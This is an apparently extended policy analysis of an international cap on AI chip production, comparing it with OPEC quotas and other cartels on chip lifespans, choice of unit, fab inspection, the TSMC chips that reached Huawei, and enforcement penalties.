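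In *The Closing Window* (2026), MIRI researcher Barnett argues that governments should protect this power now, even if they do not yet want to restrain AI. He calls the concentrated chip supply chain a "governance asset" because inspectors can track new chips more easily when only a few facilities make them. He recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment, or at a minimum allowing its spread only to countries that would probably accept inspections later. He rates losing the ability to track new production as difficult to reverse, because a country that has learned to make its own chips will keep that knowledge.

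Barnett focuses mainly on tracking chips, but the same controls would also slow leakage. He thinks a new way to make AI chips without huge fabs is unlikely to appear soon, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

The policy would be hard to apply to China, which already lacks the EUV machines that governments might otherwise withhold. Higher chip prices would not change its plans much, since it wants independence from foreign suppliers whatever the price. Governments could still withhold DUV equipment. Low and colleagues note that without DUV imports, China cannot expand its 7-nanometre output until its own machines are good enough. China accounted for 14% of ASML's system sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce (2026). The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would cut off access to a DUV model that some Chinese fabs can still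 buy.

Withholding machines gives China a stronger reason to replace them. The Korea Herald describes American-led export controls as a cause of China's push for EUV. The controls have so far kept China's volume production at around 7 nanometres while TSMC has moved to 2 nanometres, so they have probably delayed China more than they have helped it. That could change once Chinese toolmakers can supply the country's fabs.

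Barnett envisions an agreement in which China and the United States are partners. Most of China's output would then count towards the cap instead of falling outside it. But China would probably ask for better machines in return for joining, and supplying them would spread the capacity that Barnett wants to keep concentrated. If China stayed out, the coalition could stop selling it new machines, but Chinese fabs would keep the roughly 180 DUV machines that the country imported between 2021 and 2024.

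## What is counted: barrels that are burned and chips that last

A barrel of oil can be burned only once. Apart from what it can draw from storage, the world can burn only as much oil as it pumps, so a limit on production soon limits use. An AI accelerator keeps working for years, so a cap on output would limit how many chips are added to those already running, and the total could keep growing for a long time.

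Suppose the world has a stock of 10 million accelerators, owners retire a fifth of the stock each year, and governments allow 4 million new chips a year. After one year, 8 million of the original chips are left and the stock is 12 million. After five years it is about 16.7 million. Growth slows because owners retire more chips each year as the stock grows, and the stock approaches 20 million, the size at which owners would retire as many chips each year as the cap allows.

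If *S* is this year's stock, *d* is the share that owners retire each year and *c* is the cap, then:

- next year's stock = (1 − *d*) × *S* + *c*;
- long-run stock = *c* / *d*.

The starting stock affects how long the adjustment takes but not where it ends. To hold the stock at 10 million, governments would have to set the cap at 2 million, half the level in the example. If they allowed no new chips, the stock would halve in about three years.

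### How many chips there are and how long they last

The research group Epoch AI measures the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, the group compares each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A chip twice as fast as the H100 counts as two.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Between 12 million and 16 million were probably running, because buyers need time to install them. The 20 million total is close to the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten reported, a figure that may also measure performance rather than count physical chips. The stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were sold that year. Epoch AI expected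 similar growth in 2026.

Estimates of how long the chips last vary much more. Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, puts their useful life at one to three years, relying partly on an unnamed Google architect who said that chips under typical AI workloads last one or two years, and three at most. The big cloud companies spread the cost of their chips over five or six years in their accounts, which a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) considers far too long. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) say Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, its own accelerators, at full utilisation. If they are right, heavy use does not destroy every chip within three years, though the surviving TPUs are little evidence of how many failed earlier. Epoch AI assumes a typical lifespan of three to six years.

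The table shows what would have happened if governments had frozen output at the 2025 level of 13 million H100-equivalents a year, starting from a stock of 20 million. It assumes that owners retire the same share of the stock every year.

| Average service life | Stock after five years (millions) | Long-run stock (millions) | Cap that would hold the stock at 20 million (millions a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
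| 2 years | 26 | 26 | 10 |
| 3 years | 36 | 39 | 6.7 |
| 6 years | 55 | 78 | 3.3 |
| 8 years | 61 | 104 | 2.5 |

The stock could grow faster than this at first, because most of the chips are new. If every chip lasted exactly six years, then by the end of 2030 owners would have retired only those sold before 2025, and the stock would already have reached 78 million.

Scher and colleagues want production to replace ageing chips and allow modest expansion, so the cap would be slightly above the number of chips that owners retire. That number is hard to set a cap by, because the last column shows that it could be anywhere from 2.5 million to 10 million a year for a stock of 20 million. States with fabs would have a reason to argue that chips wear out quickly, much as Iraq had a reason to claim a high oil capacity.

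A cap would also change how long chips stay in use. Owners replace many chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity and space, not because the old ones have broken. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that Nvidia's V100, released in 2018, sold second-hand for about $60 in March 2026, after losing more than 99% of its value. Yet the paper used old chips of this kind to run a language model with 70 billion parameters. If new chips became scarce, old ones would be worth more and owners would keep them longer.

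Something like this has already happened without a cap. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that rental prices kept rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. Under a cap, service lives would therefore probably be towards the long end of the range, where the stock grows most.

The largest AI developers could keep growing even if the total stock of AI chips stayed constant. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. If the two companies started with a fifth of a fixed stock and grew at that pace by outbidding everyone else, they would have all of it in about 14 months. They probably wouldn't get that far, because Google and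 Meta own about a third of the world's AI chips and want them for their own use. But a cap on total output does not by itself limit the size of the biggest training run, which is why Scher and colleagues limit training runs separately.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

The threefold yearly fall in training computation that Scher and colleagues cite is at the low end of published estimates. Barnett gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold, which is so wide that nobody can have measured the rate well. The estimates also track how much less computation developers need to match an existing level of ability, so they do not directly show how fast the most capable systems improve.

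Even the low estimate is a problem for a cap. Useful capacity here means the stock of chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, the stock has to fall by two thirds a year to keep useful capacity constant. Halting production completely would not shrink it that fast. If chips lasted an average of three years, the stock would fall by a third each year and useful capacity would still double. With an average life of six years, useful capacity would grow to two and a half times its size each year.

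A cap would slow growth considerably, though, if the low estimate is right. Without a cap, if the stock tripled every year, useful capacity would grow ninefold a year. With output frozen at the 2025 level and an average chip life of six years, the stock would grow by about half in the first year, and useful capacity would grow about 4.5-fold. By the fifth year the stock would be growing by less than a tenth a year, and almost all the remaining growth would come from algorithms. If the estimate of 60 is right, useful capacity would grow almost 90-fold in the first year even with the cap, and limits on chips would matter much less than limits on research.

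These calculations treat the two kinds of progress as independent, which they probably are not. Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments on accelerators, so a shortage of chips could slow their work. But the shortage could also lead companies to work harder on efficiency, as high prices led tin buyers to use less tin. No evidence from an actual cap shows which effect would be stronger.

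Software also gets more work out of installed chips. Analysts cited by Fortune say it can make Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times faster than when the chip was new. That is a gain of only about 15% to 25% a year, but it applies to chips that have already been made, which an output cap can't limit.

Oil users economise too, and exporters who lose revenue as cars need less fuel can cut output again. A cap on chips, however, no longer limits AI as intended once AI needs fewer chips. Governments would then have to restrict algorithmic research, keep lowering the cap or switch off existing chips. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since researchers cannot unlearn a method. A later cut in chip output could offset some of the gain, but slowly, because existing chips would keep running.

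### Choosing a unit

A quota in barrels measures roughly what the exporter sells, although oil comes in different grades. An accelerator has several properties that matter, and designers can trade one for another. Whichever property governments counted, producers would try to get more AI computing out of each unit of quota.

| Unit of the cap | How producers could adapt |
|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | Put denser circuits on each wafer, and give accelerators a larger share of the wafers |
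| Accelerators | Make each one bigger, with more processors in a single unit |
| Total computing performance | Improve memory and the links between chips, which do not count |
| Memory bandwidth, the speed at which processors can read memory | Add arithmetic circuits, and keep more data in SRAM on the processor if the rule counts only outside memory |
| HBM | Use less of it per processor, or switch to other kinds of memory |

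A plain count of chips is the easiest measure to understand and probably the worst choice. Even the number of chips is ambiguous. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million of its Blackwell GPUs, but Epoch AI counts 3 million, because each Blackwell unit contains two processors, which Huang counted separately. Under a cap on units, designers would combine more processors in each one. Newer chips are also faster. If the average new chip improved by 30% a year, the same number of new chips would provide twice as much computing performance in less than three years. The stock, measured by performance, would then never level off.

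Total computing performance is closer to what governments would want to limit, and they could express it in H100-equivalents. But Epoch AI calls its H100-equivalent measure an imperfect proxy, because a chip's real speed can differ from its specification. Chipmakers could exploit that difference by adding memory. The H200, an update of the H100, has similar processing speed but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. It counts as about one H100-equivalent, although the extra memory lets it run larger models and serve more users at once.

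Companies have already redesigned accelerators to meet legal limits. When the United States restricted exports to China in 2022, Nvidia began selling the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips that met the new rules. The government banned both in October 2023. In February 2024 Nvidia began shipping the H20, another chip made for China, which the government banned in April 2025. The rules had an effect, since the H20 did much less arithmetic than an ordinary Hopper chip. But each time, Nvidia had a legal product on sale within months, and officials took a year or more to ban it. Epoch AI estimates that chips made for China provided around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales while they were legal.

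One advantage of capping HBM is that little besides AI chips uses it. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took more than 90% of the supply by value in 2025. Memory also rose from 52% to 63% of their spending on chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI, so they would find it hard to design around a shortage quickly. Governments would have to count gigabytes instead of stacks, because a quota on stacks would encourage companies to put more memory layers in each stack. Some Google and Amazon accelerators are moving from stacks of eight layers to stacks of twelve. A quota in gigabytes would encourage designs that need less HBM. Each new generation currently uses more, so a fixed quota would allow fewer accelerators every year unless that changed.

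No single unit seems good enough. Limiting both total performance and gigabytes of HBM would be harder to get around than either limit alone, because the easiest way to get around a performance cap is to add memory. Officials would still have to revise the formula whenever companies introduced a new kind of chip, whereas an oil quota from 1982 would not need a new definition of a barrel.

### Lines that also make phone chips

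The same fabs make processors for accelerators, phones and laptops. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's most advanced processor wafers in 2025. Chiam and colleagues expect AI products, including the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers, to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The two estimates cover different chips and processes, so the increase from 2025 to 2026 is smaller than these figures suggest.

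A cap on accelerators would free some of TSMC's production lines, which the company would presumably use to make chips for phones and laptops. That work would keep the fab running and its engineers in practice, so TSMC could return to making accelerators later. An oil exporter can bring back spare capacity in much the same way, and in both cases a government would be tempted to use it.

Chiam and colleagues calculate that if TSMC moved a quarter of its 2026 phone wafers on the 3-nanometre process to AI, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. Each TPU v7 is worth about 2.3 H100s, so the second option comes to about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, around a quarter of the total companies sold in 2025. The switch would take about 109,000 wafers, which is only about three weeks of production at the 3-nanometre capacity TechNode (2026)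 reports for TSMC, 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month.

These accelerators would arrive more slowly than oil from idle wells. A wafer spends months in the fab, and Epoch AI assumes about ten more weeks between the finished wafer and the sale of an accelerator. The extra processors would also need HBM and packaging. Memory makers can convert ordinary DRAM lines, but HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, so they would have to give up a lot of ordinary memory. TSMC has less packaging capacity to convert, because AI chips already use more than 90% of its CoWoS capacity.

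Governments could therefore reduce the problem by limiting HBM or packaging instead of wafers. Phone production could continue, and inspectors could seal or dismantle idle packaging lines. But the limit would have to cover every suitable packaging method. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC's customers already send some work to outside packaging companies such as Amkor, and that Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's alternative to CoWoS for some chips.

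### Stockpiling before a cap

A cap would take time to negotiate, and buyers who expected it to make chips scarce would want to buy first. Barnett warns that governments might buy early to keep computing power hidden from inspectors. Companies could also store components. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory at cost at the start of 2026, and assumes that the raw materials for Nvidia's AI chips were mainly HBM. The finished goods reportedly included about 700,000 H200s, which Nvidia probably meant for Chinese customers once it had permission to export them. A cap on new HBM would not cover memory that a company had already bought, and a cap on new wafers would not cover processors waiting for packaging.

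A buying rush could not raise output much in the short run, because the leading fabs are already full. Chiam and colleagues think TSMC will be unable to meet demand for about two years, even with new capacity. Hoarders would mostly take chips from other buyers, or outbid phone companies for wafers. The larger problem is the growth that would happen anyway during the talks. If the stock of 20 million tripled in one more year without a cap, it would reach 60 million. With output frozen at the 2025 level and a six-year average life, the stock would take six to seven years to reach that size.

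Tin stocks caused harm in a different way. The American stockpile and the Tin Council's buffer stock sat unused, and they mattered because selling them would lower the price. They also had to be large to affect a world market much.

A chip stockpile can be much smaller than a tin stockpile and still defeat the purpose of a cap. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but that a few GPUs can then run it. If the training GPUs were H100s, even 100,000 would be 0.5% of the chip stock at the end of 2025, a share that in tin would have caused minor problems at most.

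Unlike tin, chips lose value in storage. A second-hand A100 cost 84% less in March 2026 than when Nvidia released it almost six years earlier, according to *DumpsterCluster*. That would discourage a trader who hoped to sell later at a profit, but not a government that wanted the computing power itself, especially as it could use the chips while it waited. To deal with such hoards, a cap would require an inventory of existing chips, which oil quotas have never needed.

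### Tolerance for cheating and for error

Modest overproduction is less serious for chips than for oil because chips last longer. OPEC's main members exceeded their quotas by about 10% on average, and all of that oil reached the market at once. If chipmakers exceeded a cap of 13 million H100-equivalents by 10%, they would add 1.3 million to a stock that would otherwise be almost 30 million after a year, an excess of just over 4%. Even at the lowest published rate of algorithmic progress, better algorithms would increase useful capacity by the same amount in about two weeks. Officials could find and correct modest overproduction a year late without much harm, provided the extra chips did not all go to one secret project.

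A chip cap would also disrupt buyers less than an oil cut, because a company that cannot buy new accelerators can keep using its old ones, while a factory without fuel has to stop. Governments would find the slow effect less welcome, because they would have to bear the cost to chipmakers from the start and wait years for most of the benefit.

The harder task would be to set the cap at the right level and keep it there. OPEC's ministers can watch the oil price and change their quotas at the next meeting. The members of a chip agreement would have to estimate how fast old chips were going out of service, how much better the new ones were and how far algorithms had improved. The last estimate could be wrong by a factor of 20. A cap that was strict when they signed could be loose two years later even if no one cheated. They would have to renegotiate it repeatedly, and many cartels have broken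 up over such bargaining.

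## Detecting and punishing overproduction

Officials could correct a small overrun in chip output a year late, but only if they detected it. The American economist George Stigler made detection central to his theory of collusion in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). Sellers who agree on a high price can each gain by secretly offering a few customers a discount. The agreement holds only if the other sellers can discover these discounts, which they usually have to infer from lost sales. Stigler thought discounts were easiest to detect in public tenders, where the government opens sealed bids and announces every price, so cartel members can see who undercut the agreed price.

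A limit on quantity is easier to police than a price, because a producer can hide a discount more easily than a warehouse of extra goods. According to Levenstein and Suslow's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), Stigler considered fixed market shares probably the most efficient defence against secret price cuts. But he also expected more cheating where customers are large, because one secret deal can then win a big part of the market. This is a concern for accelerators because most of them go to a handful of cloud companies and AI developers. Levenstein and Suslow looked for this effect in price-fixing cartels and did not find it, but their test was weak because few of the cartels sold to concentrated industries.

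### What outsiders can see

Most exported oil travels by ship or pipeline. Analysts track tankers by radio transponder and satellite, and compare the cargoes with customs records, refinery use and oil in storage. OPEC+ judges its members by the estimates of several outside firms, which revealed the gap of 400,000 barrels a day in Iraq's figures. The method works less well for oil that a country burns at home and for tankers that switch off their transponders, as many carrying Iranian oil do.

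Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a fab for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex to hide. They expect this to change if dangerous AI comes to need much less computing power, since simpler and smaller fabs would then be enough.

Sources differ on how many fabs are relevant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives fewer than 20, Barnett and colleagues write of dozens, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants support the TSMC process used to make most AI chips in 2025. These sources are probably counting different things, but inspectors could cover all the fabs even if the highest count is right.

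A fab's output is much harder to see than the fab itself. A supertanker carries about 2 million barrels of oil, while a fab that makes 25,000 wafers a month produces less than 40 tonnes of them a year, which would fit in one cargo plane. Satellite images and electricity use can show that a fab is running, but they reveal little about whether it is making phone chips or accelerators, or how many of the chips work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a chip's function is difficult to judge from its appearance.

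Trade statistics sometimes help detect overproduction. In a vitamin B2 cartel, the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche checked on its Japanese partner, Takeda, by reading Japan's export figures. This worked because Takeda was the only cartel member making the vitamin in Japan. Taiwan's exports of advanced processors are similarly informative about TSMC. South Korea's exports of HBM are less informative because they combine the sales of Samsung and SK Hynix.

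### Counting chips inside a fab

To count accelerators, inspectors would need four numbers:

accelerators = wafers started × processors per wafer × yield ÷ processors per accelerator.

A fab that starts 25,000 wafers a month, with 60 large processors on each, makes enough for 4.05 million accelerators a year if its yield is 45% and each accelerator uses two processors. At a yield of 50%, it makes enough for 4.5 million. If the company declared 45% when the true yield was 50%, an inspector who counted only wafers and relied on the declared yield would miss 450,000 accelerators, or 11% of the declared total.

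The company's other records would make that lie harder to sustain.

| Record | How a producer could falsify it | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | Process wafers off the books | Purchases of blank wafers, counters on the lithography machines |
| Product mix | Log accelerator wafers as phone-chip wafers | The masks in use, samples taken during production |
| Yield | Write off working processors as scrap | Supervised testing and destruction of rejects |
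| HBM received | Buy memory off the books | The memory makers' own delivery records |
| Units packaged | Use an undeclared packaging plant | Missing processors and memory at the declared plants |

Masks are the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of a chip. Every design needs its own set, so a log of which masks a machine used with which wafers would show what the fab was making.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides the best check on a falsely reported yield. If each accelerator has eight HBM stacks, 450,000 hidden accelerators need 3.6 million stacks beyond the declared total. The foundry would have to persuade a memory maker to falsify its delivery records and a packaging plant to falsify its output records. That is difficult when the firms are in different countries whose governments distrust one another. It is easier for Samsung, which makes both processors and HBM and can package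 them. It would be easier still in China if the whole supply chain came under one government that wanted to cheat.

Even honest records would not match on any given day, because wafers spend months in the fab and companies keep memory in stock. Inspectors would have to count the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left or was destroyed, and compare the result with the closing stock. Scher and colleagues propose treating defective chips in data centres as working ones until officials certify their destruction, and the same rule would make sense for rejected processors inside a fab.

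*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors examine a sample of chips, perhaps midway through production. A random sample can be small. If a fab has mislabelled 1% of its wafers, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it has mislabelled 0.1%, the sample has to be about 3,000 for the same chance. But sampling only covers wafers that inspectors can reach, so it would miss any in a building they do not know about.

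*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) combines company accounts with monitored gates, instruments on the production line and searches for undeclared chipmaking machines. The idea for the gates comes from a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any vehicle leaving certain factories that was large enough to carry a relevant missile. Inspectors would learn less from gate checks at a fab than at a missile factory, because a worker could carry out a tray of processors in a bag. They would therefore have to rely more on the instruments inside.

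Companies would resist this, because yields and manufacturing recipes are among their most valuable secrets. Samsung, Intel and the Chinese government would all like to know TSMC's yields. To protect these secrets, an auditor could see each company's figures and pass on only totals. Members of a European price-fixing cartel in cartonboard did this voluntarily, sending their production, sales and capacity figures to Fides, a company in Zurich, which returned combined data. A cap would still need at least one inspector with access to the individual figures, and a member that distrusted the auditor would want its own people in the fab.

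No international body has yet audited a leading-edge fab's output this way, and estimates of how soon it could begin differ. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible within a year. A later paper by Barnett and colleagues, which shares an author with the first, rated fab inspections only medium for technological readiness.

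The proposals for a cap also give little detail on how to count chips. Of the eight agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, three include fab inspections, but neither of the two with production caps does. Both of those do track chips from the factory, so part of the difference may come from how the comparison classified them. Scher and colleagues leave the monitoring methods to an annex that governments would write later.

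### The chips that reached Huawei

The best-known failure to control TSMC's output involved Huawei, which American rules had barred TSMC from supplying since 2020. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator and found a processor that TSMC had made. TSMC informed the US government and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but the United States added Sophgo to a trade blacklist in January 2025.

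Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these processors and that Huawei had them all. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated nearly 3 million, according to Reuters. Each has roughly a third of an H100's speed, so together they would equal 0.7 million to 1 million H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world stock at the end of 2024 was equivalent to about 7 million H100s. The processors may therefore have equalled a tenth or more of that stock, though Huawei still needed HBM for them and would have lost some in assembly.

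TSMC knew a lot about what it was making. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that foundries can see much of a customer's design. They also give designers the technical files needed to fit a chip to a particular fab. Heim argued that the design was for AI and that TSMC should not have made the chip for a company based in China. But a design does not identify the final user, and Sophgo was a real chip company with plausible reasons to order processors.

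The case is partly reassuring for a cap on output, which depends less on knowing the buyer than an export ban does. TSMC recorded the wafers in its own accounts, so inspectors who added them up would have counted these processors. As long as someone classified them correctly, the processors would have used up part of Taiwan's quota whoever bought them.

The way the processors were discovered is less encouraging. A private laboratory found them before the foundry or the export-control authorities did, after Huawei had put them in a product that outsiders could obtain. A government building a secret AI system would keep its accelerators in a guarded data centre, where no laboratory could examine them.

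American officials responded by checking later steps in production. Under rules announced in January 2025, foundries had to presume that a processor made at 16 nanometres or finer fell under the AI export controls. An approved designer could overcome the presumption, as could a trusted packaging company that confirmed the chip had fewer than about 30 billion transistors. Inspectors would need the same kind of cross-check to enforce an output cap.

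### Punishment by flooding the market

Oil exporters can punish a member by selling more themselves. Saudi Arabia did so in 1985 and 1986, after years of cutting its own output while other members overproduced. It tried again in March 2020, when Russia refused to join further cuts at the start of the pandemic. Saudi Arabia offered buyers large discounts and raised output from under 10 million barrels a day to about 12 million in April. The oil price fell by about a quarter in one day. Within five weeks, Russia had agreed to much larger cuts than the ones it had refused.

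The price war probably made Russia more willing to compromise, but demand was collapsing and storage was filling up, so Russia would have had to cut output soon anyway. The dispute was about what the next agreement should require, and Russia had not secretly broken the old one.

Punishment for ordinary cheating has worked less well. OPEC+ sources told Reuters in 2025 that Saudi Arabia wanted to raise output faster partly to punish Iraq and Kazakhstan for overproducing. In October 2026 Kazakhstan was still about 8% over its quota.

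A government that feared advanced AI could not credibly threaten to punish overproduction by flooding the market with accelerators, because that would bring about the outcome the safety cap was meant to prevent.

### Cutting off a cheat's supplies

The alternative is to withhold something the cheat needs. Al Ramiah and colleagues list the loss of lithography machines and design software among their penalties. Private cartels have tried similar methods. Mitsubishi cut off supplies of thermal fax paper to firms that would not sell it at the recommended price, according to a press report that Levenstein and Suslow cite. Members of a cartel for electrical carbon products refused to sell graphite to an East German competitor and undercut its prices with every customer so that it could not sell anywhere.

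For a safety cap, this punishment has a great advantage over flooding the market because it reduces the number of chips, so governments can carry it out without giving up their goal. It harms suppliers and customers as well as the offending producer.

How soon a supply cutoff hurts a producer depends on what governments withhold. A fab can keep using its old EUV machines, so a ban on new ones mainly limits growth a year or more later. Withholding spare parts and servicing works sooner, because EUV machines need constant maintenance by specialists. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Withholding HBM or packaging works fastest, because a processor without them is useless in most accelerators, but a producer that planned to cheat could stockpile HBM beforehand.

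Two American actions against Chinese memory makers show that the effect of export controls depends heavily on the target's strength. In 2018 the United States cut off exports to Fujian Jinhua, a new DRAM company. Foreign engineers left, and its plans for mass production collapsed within months. In 2022, after new export controls, American toolmakers withdrew staff from YMTC, an established maker of flash memory. YMTC struggled but stayed in business and bought more Chinese equipment.

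The same threat would be strong against Rapidus, which depends on foreign machines and a foreign process. Samsung would also find it hard to ignore, because it needs ASML's machines to make both processors and memory. The threat would have less force against China, which is building its own supply chain and already manages without EUV. The penalty would not affect chips a state had already made.

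TSMC presents a different difficulty, because cutting it off would deprive the world of most of its new accelerators and many of its phone and laptop processors. SK Hynix would lose the main destination for its HBM, and governments whose companies needed chips would press for a quick settlement. TSMC could therefore doubt that anyone would cut it off completely for a small overrun.

A smaller penalty would be more credible. If TSMC made 100,000 accelerators too many, memory makers could deliver 800,000 fewer HBM stacks over the following months, eight for each extra accelerator. That would both punish the overrun and cancel it. South Korea would have to agree, though, and its companies would lose sales because of TSMC's overproduction.

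Suppliers would bear similar costs if governments withheld machines. Samsung's recent order for about 20 EUV machines is worth around €4.8 billion at the average price ASML received in the third quarter of 2026, which is more than ASML earned from all EUV sales that quarter. ASML could sell the machines to other customers as long as some were waiting. But fewer companies would want to expand under a tight cap, so the Dutch government might ask the other members to compensate ASML before blocking a sale.

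Who decides on punishment also affects whether the threat of it is credible. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China must both approve every transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between members, after considering whether the buyer might divert it or leave the agreement. If either were suspected of cheating, it could not veto its own punishment, because the other could deny it equipment by withholding approval. But either country could also block a harmless sale to win a concession on something else.

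Challenge inspections are harder to carry out under the draft because the Executive Council must approve them, and its decisions to act require consensus. On that reading, the United States or China could refuse an inspection of its own fabs. The other country could respond to a refusal by blocking equipment, but it would be acting on suspicion instead of evidence.

A penalty must also be large enough to make up for undetected overruns. If inspectors catch half of them, the penalty must be more than twice the gain for the expected loss to exceed the gain. Governments can set such a penalty for a chipmaker that wants extra sales, but they may find no commercial penalty large enough to deter a state that expects the extra chips to give it a lasting military advantage.

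### How retaliation and compensation worked in cartels

Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average. The economists used a combined 654 years of cartel activity to estimate how various features changed a cartel's chance of ending in a given year. They separated cartels that the authorities broke up from those that ended from within.

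This second group included 17 cartels in which a member applied for amnesty, because that member had chosen to leave. Six others ended mainly because of cheating, and seven because outside producers had grown.

The table gives hazard ratios for a cartel ending from within. A ratio of 2 means a cartel with the feature was twice as likely to end this way in any year as an otherwise similar cartel without it.

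| Feature | Share of cartels | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Members retaliated against cheating | 19% | 4.11 |
| Agreed compensation scheme | 33% | 0.14 |
| Active trade association | 31% | 0.22 |
| Explicit division of markets | 80% | 0.59, not statistically significant |
| Each additional member | average of 7.4 members | 0.94, not statistically significant |

Under a compensation scheme, members agreed in advance what would happen if someone sold too much. In the vitamin A cartel, a company that was ahead of its quota had to slow its sales. If it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it bought vitamins from the companies that had fallen short. Members imposed retaliation, such as a price war, on a company without its cooperation.

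The result for compensation is more reliable than the result for retaliation. The compensation ratio stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 in every version of the analysis. The retaliation ratio fell to 2.47 and was no longer statistically significant in a version that used a smaller sample and allowed for industry concentration. In most other versions it was above 3 but met only a weaker standard of significance. It is also based on about 15 cartels that retaliated.

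Levenstein and Suslow conclude that "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." The data record whether a cartel ever retaliated but not when, so retaliation may have been a symptom of existing trouble rather than the cause of a breakup. In a cartel for insulated pipes, prices in major markets fell by 20% after the Danish producer Løgstør rejected terms proposed by ABB, the market leader. Like Saudi Arabia's quarrel with Russia, this one was over the terms of the deal, and the cartel survived it.

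An effective threat may also never appear in the data as retaliation, because nobody has to carry it out. Almost all the cartels in the study relied on some threat of punishment. The finding therefore gives no reason to leave penalties out of a chip agreement, though frequent use of them would be a bad sign. Compensation schemes may also be partly a sign of existing trust, which members need before they can agree on one.

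Levenstein and Suslow did not find that cartels with fewer members last longer, as the simple repeated-game model predicts, and they report that every comparable study had also failed to find this effect. This counts against the claim that a few chipmakers could maintain a cap more easily than many oil exporters. However, their data may contain too few large, loosely organised cartels to reveal the effect, since most of the cartels were in concentrated industries and many of the larger ones had help from a trade association.

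### Whether the findings apply to governments

As in their earlier review, Levenstein and Suslow left out state-run cartels such as OPEC. The illegal cartels they studied could not go to court, and most avoided direct payments that would leave evidence. Governments could write compensation into a treaty, audit it openly and pay for it. A chipmaker that broke its quota would face a regulator with legal powers, so price wars between private companies are weak evidence of how well a cap could be enforced against chipmakers.

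The findings are more relevant to relations between governments, because no court could force the United States or China to comply. The benefit of trade associations suggests that a permanent body for settling disputes might help, by giving members a place to negotiate before they began withholding one another's supplies.

Making up for overproduction with later cuts suits chips well because they last for years. Suppose a country makes 100,000 accelerators too many one year and 100,000 fewer than its quota the next. If chips last six years on average, about 17,000 of the extra ones have gone out of service by then. The world stock ends up slightly smaller than if the country had complied, though someone has had the extra chips for a year. A company whose yields improved faster than expected could make up for an honest overrun in this way, without anyone having to prove bad faith.

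Payments between members would not always be enough to correct overproduction. If Samsung exceeds its quota by as much as Intel falls short, Samsung can pay Intel and the total stays within the cap. If every member exceeds its quota, payments don't reduce the total, so members have to cut later output or retire existing chips.

Since 2020, OPEC+ members that exceed their quotas have promised to make extra cuts in later months. Iraq and Kazakhstan have repeatedly submitted new schedules for these cuts and then continued to overproduce. The alliance has survived, but the promises have done little to keep those two members within their quotas, because no one can enforce them. A chip agreement could make the extra cuts less voluntary by reducing a country's deliveries of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as soon as inspectors confirmed that it had overproduced, provided that the country did not make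 its own HBM.

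## Limiting output for safety instead of for price

Members of a chip agreement would need fewer penalties if they had their own reasons to limit output. An oil exporter that secretly exceeds its quota is still trying to earn money, which is why it joined OPEC. A government that joined a chip cap out of fear of AI would increase that danger by overproducing. But it would keep all the gains from the extra chips, while other countries bore part of the added risk.

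### Three countries and a shared danger

Suppose three countries make AI chips, and each can exceed its quota. The extra output is worth 10 to the country that makes it. It also raises the risk of a disaster, and that added risk does 4 in harm to each of the three countries. The total harm is 12, so the group loses 2 whenever one country overproduces. The table shows how one country fares depending on what the others do.

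| Other countries that overproduce | Result if it keeps to its quota | Result if it overproduces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 |
| One | −4 | 2 |
| Both | −8 | −2 |

In every row, the country does better by 6 if it overproduces, because it gains 10 and bears only 4 of the harm. If all three overproduce, each ends up with −2 instead of the 0 it would get if they all kept to their quotas. A member of the metal cartel who considers cheating faces the same kind of choice, so a safety motive alone doesn't remove the temptation. Without any threat, a country would keep to its quota only if it valued its own share of the harm at more than 10.

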